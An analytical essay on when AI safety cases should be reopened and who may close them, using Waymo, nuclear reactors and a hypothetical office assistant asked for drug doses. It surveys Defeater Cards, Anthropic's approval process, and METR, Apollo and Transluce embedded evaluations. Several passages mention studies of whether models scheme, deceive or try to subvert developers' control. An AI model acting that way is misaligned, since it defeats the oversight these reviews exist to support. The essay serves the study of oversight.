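Waymo placed a narrower restriction on its driverless taxis in May 2026, when it stopped freeway rides after its cars drove into construction zones. It later told federal regulators about more than a dozen such incidents. *Waymo Resumes Freeway Operations After Software Fix* (KSTE, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles, updated the software that recognises scenes and plans routes, and resumed freeway rides after two months. *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) adds that the update was also meant to help the cars with emergency road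 closures.

On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a closed section of a freeway near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) restricted Waymo's permit on 11 November, and KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* quotes the DMV's finding that the driverless freeway service posed an "imminent hazard". Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every state but continued rides on ordinary streets. Only five of its 13 operating areas had freeway rides, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

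The July update was evidence that Waymo had done something about construction zones, but not that its cars could now handle them reliably. The DMV wants proof that the system can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, and has set no date for lifting the restriction (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo had announced further recalls by 21 November (Chen, 2026, *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*), but a recall can't provide that proof either.

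Waymo also points out that it has 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers. This is a good reason to let the taxis continue on ordinary streets, but it is weak evidence about construction zones, which presumably account for few of the miles in that average.

A restriction can also make it harder to gather the evidence needed to lift it. Waymo says it is still testing on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel, but KQED reports that California's order covers testing as well as operation. If the order rules out supervised tests, Waymo will find it harder to show that its cars have improved.

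### Restricting the office assistant

The office company could follow the DOE steps within a few days. Suppose it reads the flagged conversations, checks a larger sample and finds that users ask for a drug dose in 1 of every 200 conversations. It can block these requests or route them to a pharmacist, tell its reviewers, and work out how the new use affects its safety argument. It doesn't need to withdraw the assistant, since nobody doubts its use for spreadsheets.

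The block has to work, though. Suppose the assistant handles a million conversations a day, so that 5,000 ask for a dose, and the company uses its monitoring software as the filter. That software catches 80% of dosing requests and wrongly flags 0.2% of everything else:

blocked correctly: 0.8 × 5,000 = 4,000

missed: 0.2 × 5,000 = 1,000

blocked by mistake: 0.002 × 995,000 = 1,990

The 1,000 missed requests amount to 1 in 1,000 conversations, the share the reviewers originally accepted, so the company has restored its premise numerically. But the filter misses the requests that are hardest to recognise, such as a carer's draft email about a patient's tablets. Those may be the most dangerous to answer, so the company would be unwise to treat them as typical.

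The office company could also narrow the stated scope of its safety case to exclude medication. Changing the terms of use would take a few minutes but would stop almost nobody from asking about medication. Waymo can enforce its narrower scope because it knows where the freeways are and chooses its cars' routes. The office company can't tell in advance which conversations will turn to medication, so it has to measure how many dosing requests get past its filter. It could do this by sending disguised requests through the filter and counting how many are answered.

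Each way of ending the emergency measures needs different evidence:

| What the company wants to do | What it has to show | What isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the doubt and lift the block | A checked count from before the block puts requests at or below 1 in 1,000 | Requests fell after the block |
| Keep the block and exclude dosing from the scope | Disguised requests rarely get through, and regular tests continue | New terms of use |
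| Let the assistant answer | Pharmacists find the answers safe, including those to carers and confused patients | An update, or a good average over all conversations |
| Revise the claim about dosing | Evidence supports limits on both the number of requests and the rate of dangerous answers | A higher limit on requests alone |

The first row matters because people stop asking questions that an assistant refuses to answer. Requests may therefore fall after the block only because it is working, and they could return as soon as the company lifts it.

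Testing the answers gives the company much more room than counting the requests. The earlier total of 7 harmful replies per thousand treated every answer about a dose as harmful. Suppose pharmacists check 3,000 realistic answers and find none dangerous, which supports a limit of about 1 in 1,000 for dangerous answers. The total is then at most:

2 + 5 × 0.001 = 2.005 per thousand

This is well below the reviewers' limit of 5. But with 5,000 requests a day, a rate of 1 in 1,000 would still mean five dangerous answers a day. To show from tests alone that the assistant gives fewer than one a month, the company would need about 450,000 test answers with no dangerous ones. So the company needs a separate limit for dangerous doses, and probably a permanent rule that questions about drugs such as warfarin go to a pharmacist.

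For other drugs, the company could bring the answers back gradually and learn from them, as EDF learned from running Reactor 4. The assistant could draft replies to 2% of dosing requests (100 a day), and pharmacists could check each reply before the user sees it. After a month the company would have 3,000 checked answers to real questions. If the results were good, the reviewers could permit unchecked answers for six months and require a new review before extending that period.

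### Where the comparison with reactors fails

EDF found the cracks while Reactor 3 was already off, so it only had to keep the reactor off. The office company has to take away something people are using, and some of them will look for it elsewhere. Suppose 1,000 people each ask the company's assistant a dosing question, and it gives dangerous answers to 1 in 500. If the company lets it answer, two people will receive dangerous answers. If the company refuses the questions, 400 people may ask a pharmacist and be safer, but if the other 600 turn to an assistant that gives dangerous answers to 1 in 100, six of them will receive one.

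The company's safety case would look better after the refusal even if people turned to a worse source of advice, because its top claim covers only the risk from the company's own assistant. That possibility is a good reason to route people to a pharmacist instead of simply refusing, but it does little to justify doing nothing, since a company will readily believe that its competitors' products are worse. Before relying on this argument, the company should measure how its own assistant and the likely alternatives answer the same questions.

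Restrictions can also cause problems. A care worker on a night shift may have come to depend on the assistant, and a sudden refusal could leave her without help. DOE grants temporary permissions to allow for the problems that stopping can cause, but the contractor has to add safeguards and explain why it needs to continue. The office company could similarly keep the service open to care homes, with a pharmacist checking the answers, while it blocks dosing requests from everyone else.

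The company can test more easily than EDF could, because it can put thousands of questions to a private copy of the assistant while the public version refuses them. EDF couldn't copy Reactor 3, and had to run other reactors for months to see how their bricks aged. A software company therefore has less excuse for leaving a safety case open for two years, at least when it can check the answers as easily as a pharmacist can check a dose.

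The comparison fails completely once a developer has released a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, for anyone to download. Waymo could update thousands of taxis because it controls them. A developer can publish a safer version and warn people about the old one, but it can't delete their copies or make them install a filter, so it can't carry out DOE's first step.

A safety case for released weights therefore shouldn't depend on an assumption about how people will use the model if the developer could make that assumption true again only by restricting the model. If the developer can't predict how many people will ask about doses, it has to show before release that the risk would be acceptable even if very many people did. If it can't show this, it should keep the weights private and offer the model through a service it can still restrict.

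## Who may close the case again, and on what record?

Once the office company has blocked dosing requests and tested its assistant's answers, someone has to decide whether the revised safety case justifies lifting the block. Whoever signs it needs to see what went wrong and how the company dealt with it. The revised case will probably look convincing, with a better figure for dosing requests and a top claim that follows from the claims beneath it, but it could look much the same if the company had only rewritten the sentence that turned out to be false.

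### What the record should contain

In *Defeater Cards*, published in June 2026, Usman Gohar and colleagues propose a standard record for each doubt about a safety case. They reviewed 46 papers, mostly about how engineers document and assess such doubts, and derived 16 criteria for a good record. For instance, a record should identify the system version in which someone found the problem, give reasons for accepting or dismissing the doubt, and keep the arguments that failed. Gohar and colleagues think an auditor can learn as much from rejected arguments as from accepted ones.

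A card arranges this information under six questions. Just before sign-off, the office company's card might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Status | Version 2, open until the reviewers accept the repair |
| What? | The case allowed 1 dosing request per 1,000 conversations, but a checked sample found 5. This challenges the claim that tested use represents real use. |
| Why? | The company didn't test dosing because it expected few requests. It also assumed, without writing it down, that a wrong dose is no worse than any other harmful reply. |
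| Who? | An analyst found the rise, and two pharmacists marked the test answers. None of them has worked in a care home. |
| When? | The rise began when a chain of care homes bought the assistant. Look again if requests pass 10 in 1,000 or another care provider signs up. |
| Where? | All questions about doses, including requests to draft emails about a patient's tablets |
| How? | Questions about drugs such as warfarin go to a pharmacist. For other drugs, 3,000 test answers included no dangerous ones, which still allows for about five dangerous answers a day. |

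The most useful entry may be the note that nobody involved has worked in a care home, because it gives a reviewer reason to ask whether the test questions were realistic. Gohar and colleagues want contributors to state their expertise but not their names, to protect their privacy. That is reasonable for a card that other teams may reuse, but a sign-off needs a name because someone has to answer for the decision.

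Gohar and colleagues tried the format on two very different systems. One was a drone that combines radio signals, radar and a camera to avoid other aircraft. Its safety case assumed that the sensors would compensate for each other's errors, but when they are badly calibrated, combining them magnifies the errors they share. In two of eight test flights, the drone was late to take evasive action. The proposed repair stops the camera from pointing too close to the sun, but the same card lists radar clutter as a cause, which the repair doesn't address. A reviewer can spot this gap quickly because the cause and the repair are on one page.

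The other system was a circuit made of DNA strands, a technology that could one day help deliver drugs inside the body. The circuit is meant to register the order in which chemicals arrive, but its timing drifted in the laboratory because the design figures came from idealised conditions. After adjustments, its timing stayed within about 5% of the prediction. The card lists the problem as "mitigated" but includes a warning that temperature can still upset the timing, so a later reviewer wouldn't think the problem was fully fixed.

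These examples show that the format can hold the right information, but not that it improves decisions. Gohar and colleagues filled in the cards themselves and left user studies to later work. Nobody has tested whether reviewers with cards find more faults, or whether busy engineers fill them in honestly. Gohar and colleagues suggest searching logs and failure histories and bringing in outside assessors to stop companies from leaving out the serious doubts. The office company could give an outsider its list of fast-growing uses and ask which ones have no card.

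### Does the person signing understand the case?

A full record is of little use if the person who signs hasn't understood it. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) argue that a good safety case used to be enough to show that its writers understood the system. They think this is changing because developers are under more time pressure and increasingly use AI to write documents, which can be coherent even if no one has thought them through.

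One proposal makes two additions to a safety case. The first, an Understanding Basis, explains why the available understanding is good enough for a particular decision. Its writers check that the argument is consistent, supported by evidence, and in agreement with what people outside the project know, and they explain any disagreement with that outside knowledge. They also list the argument's simplifications and ask whether each is "true enough" for the decision. For example, counting every harmful reply equally is no longer true enough once people ask the office assistant about doses.

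The second addition is a Personal Understanding Statement, in which the signatory claims to understand enough to make the decision. They must understand four things: the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, what the decision is for and what happens if it is wrong, and why the company is considering this decision instead of another. For each, the signatory should be able to follow the reasoning, explain it, predict how a change would affect it, challenge it and say how to revise it. Barrett and colleagues suggest exercises such as defending the case without AI help, or finding the flaw in a plausible argument that an AI has written.

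Signatories also have to separate what they grasp themselves from what they take on trust, and justify the trust. Finally, they list what they don't understand and judge whether the decision depends on it. A manager at the office company might write:

- She can explain why the old dosing premise failed.
- She trusts the pharmacists' marking, because two of them marked each answer separately and rarely disagreed.
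- She doesn't know how the model works out a dose, but her decision depends only on how good the answers are.
- She doesn't know whether the test questions resemble those that care workers ask, and her decision does depend on that.

She shouldn't sign until she has resolved the last point or found someone whose judgement on it she has good reason to trust.

But the chain of trust can be long. A chief executive may rely on a technical director, who relies on a head of research, who relies on the safety engineers. Barrett and colleagues leave open how the person at the top could show that such a chain deserves trust.

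The chain may also cross from one company to another. Barrett and colleagues imagined a robotics company that wanted to use Google DeepMind's model to write software, and tried to reuse DeepMind's argument that the model was unable to scheme. But that argument covered use inside Google under Google's own oversight, which a customer who buys the model doesn't get. It also covered only "severe" harm, which the reviewers had taken to mean more than $1 billion, whereas the robotics company wanted to keep its losses below $10 million. Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers supply a safety case for the model as a component, stating the conditions under which it holds, as suppliers do in other safety-critical industries. If the office company builds its assistant on another developer's model, its manager would need such a document to justify relying on that developer's claims about medication.

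### When to stop patching

Barrett and colleagues use the word "rupture" for the point at which an established way of thinking fails because it meets something radically new. The people responsible should then re-examine their assumptions, evidence and judgement instead of forcing the new fact into the old argument. For the office company, one dosing card probably isn't a rupture. But if people also use the assistant to choose cleaning chemicals, rewire plugs and identify mushrooms, the company is in effect running a general advice service rather than selling an office assistant, and the reviewers should ask for a safety case for that service.

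A company may not notice a rupture, because a case can become more coherent as it gets worse. Barrett and colleagues suggest asking whether the case leaves out awkward facts, plays down experts' disagreements, absorbs anomalies too easily, or becomes coherent only by narrowing the system's boundary. The office company would fail the last test if it declared health conversations out of scope without preventing them.

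Narrowing a proposal can be legitimate. In the robotics example, the team couldn't make a convincing case for using the model throughout the company, so it limited the proposal to a coding tool for product developers. It also widened the system to include checks on the code and safeguards in the robots, and changed the decision from whether to deploy the tool to whether to pay for more controls and evidence. This narrowing was legitimate because the excluded uses would not happen if the restriction worked, and because the team added the things that safety depended on.

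The evidence for the method is still slight. Four people, supported by a team leader and the method's developer, spent 12 weeks on two scenarios. The robotics company was fictional, and its new controls had no test results. The other scenario was the argument of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the team only sketched how the method might apply to it. The team devised tests of a decision-maker's understanding but never gave them to a decision-maker. Encouragingly, writing the statements made team members admit to gaps in their understanding of a case they had worked on themselves. But they had no product to sell, and an executive facing a launch date may be less willing to sign a statement that admits such gaps.

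### Who approves at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) leaves the decision inside the company. Anthropic's experts draft each Risk Report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff, decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for developing and releasing models. They then share the report with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of Anthropic's directors. These two bodies have to approve the report only if a major part of Anthropic's reason for going ahead is that its models add little to the risk from other companies' models.

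An outside review is required if a report covers a model that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits so much that readers can't judge the conclusions. In April 2026, Anthropic also gave the trust the power to request an outside review and to approve the reviewers. Reviewers may publish anything that isn't confidential, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

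But their review can come too late to affect the approval. Reviewers receive the report up to a week after the board and the trust do, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days. If the office company followed the same timetable, a reviewer's criticism could arrive 37 days after the board received a case that the chief executive had already approved. At 5,000 dosing requests a day, the assistant would have answered 185,000 by then. Anthropic does usually ask trusted outsiders for comments before approval, and it hopes eventually to complete the full review before the board and the trust consider the report.

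An outsider can still usefully follow a revision. According to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the nonprofit evaluator METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February report with access to a draft of an internal review, five passages missing from the public version, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR expected Anthropic to make the changes to the public report that its updated review anticipated, and promised another review if the actual changes materially affected its opinions. A reviewer of the office company's case should make the same commitment, because a company can agree that there is a fault and still repair it badly.

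In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR was getting "employee-like access" to the company. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team's six members can publish their conclusions and that Anthropic cannot veto them. However, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

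METR's first results show that an evaluator can learn a lot this way, but that the public may see little of it. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR calculated from the private version of the report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR then spent eleven weeks at the company and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

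The factor of 2 matters because Anthropic's policy treats a doubling of the rate of progress, if AI plausibly caused much of it, as one way of crossing the threshold for automated research. METR's estimate is too uncertain to settle whether a model has crossed it, since METR would not be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Even a firm finding would not settle this officially, because the policy leaves that decision to Anthropic.

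### OpenAI's assessors and the EU

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements in November with four outside organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own conclusions, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the company's control over them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception.

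OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) finds the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that the pilot falls short of Altman's promise. Apollo did secure the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so readers should be able to tell whether a clean result reflects a lack of access.

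The scope of these projects matters as much as the access. Apollo and Transluce are studying how models behave and how OpenAI tests them, not what the public uses ChatGPT for, so they might never come across a new use that made a premise about ordinary customers false.

The EU's AI Office has stronger powers. Under the AI Act, the European Commission, which the office is part of, can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and make a developer restrict or recall it. In effect, it can force a case open. Britain's nuclear regulator also decided when the case could be closed before Hunterston B could restart, but the AI Office doesn't routinely make that decision. Developers who send it Model Reports under the code of practice don't need its approval to release a model or finish an update.

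| Outsider | Can it force a case open? | Can it delay the closing? | Can it publish a view? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers of Anthropic's Risk Reports | No | No | Yes, except for confidential information |
| METR's team at Anthropic | No | No | Yes, after any redactions |
| OpenAI's four assessors | No | No | Yes, after any redactions and delays |
| EU AI Office | Yes, by using its legal powers | Not routinely, but the Commission can restrict or recall the model | Its main power is enforcement |

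Publishing a view can still have an effect, since customers, journalists and regulators may act on it. But a company willing to put up with the criticism can close its case anyway.

### How independent should the approver be?

Developers have good reasons to want to keep the decision to close the case. Their staff know the system, can read its logs and can add a filter within hours. METR's eleven-week study, by contrast, took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people and mainly addressed one question. If an outsider had to approve every change, urgent repairs would wait for someone who understood the system less well.

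On the other hand, the developer usually loses money for as long as the case stays open, which gives it a reason to close the case quickly. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, doubts that METR can counter this incentive. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would have to stand aside, that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic could revoke whatever authority it has given METR. Anthropic's policy does bar people from reviewing its Risk Reports if they have a financial interest in the company, or if they are related to, living with or romantically involved with anyone there, but it doesn't bar them for friendship.

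Access matters as well as independence. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether monitoring covers every deployment, and that outsiders can't assess these by testing a finished model. Suppose the company's own reviewers miss 20% of serious flaws, and an outsider who can see everything misses 30%. If they make their mistakes independently, both miss:

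0.2 × 0.3 = 6%

If the company withholds the evidence needed to find half of the flaws, the outsider misses all of those and 30% of the rest, or 65% altogether. Both then miss:

0.2 × 0.65 = 13%

If the outsider has full access but thinks so much like the company's staff that she misses everything they miss, the figure rises back to 20%. A hostile evaluator without access can also miss serious flaws.

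It would make sense for different people to open and close a case. Anyone at the office company should be able to record a doubt, and the engineers should be able to restrict the assistant without asking permission, because delay could injure someone. Closing the case is less urgent once a restriction is in place, so the company could give an outside pharmacist full access to the dosing evidence, pay her the same whatever she decides, and agree in writing not to lift the restriction without her approval. It should also agree in advance who will replace her if she leaves, so that it can't get a different answer by ending her contract.

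She would sometimes be wrong, and care workers would lose a useful service while she decided. If the company kept the service open to care homes and had pharmacists check the answers, it would pay for the checks every day the case stayed open, so it would have a good reason to send her the evidence quickly.
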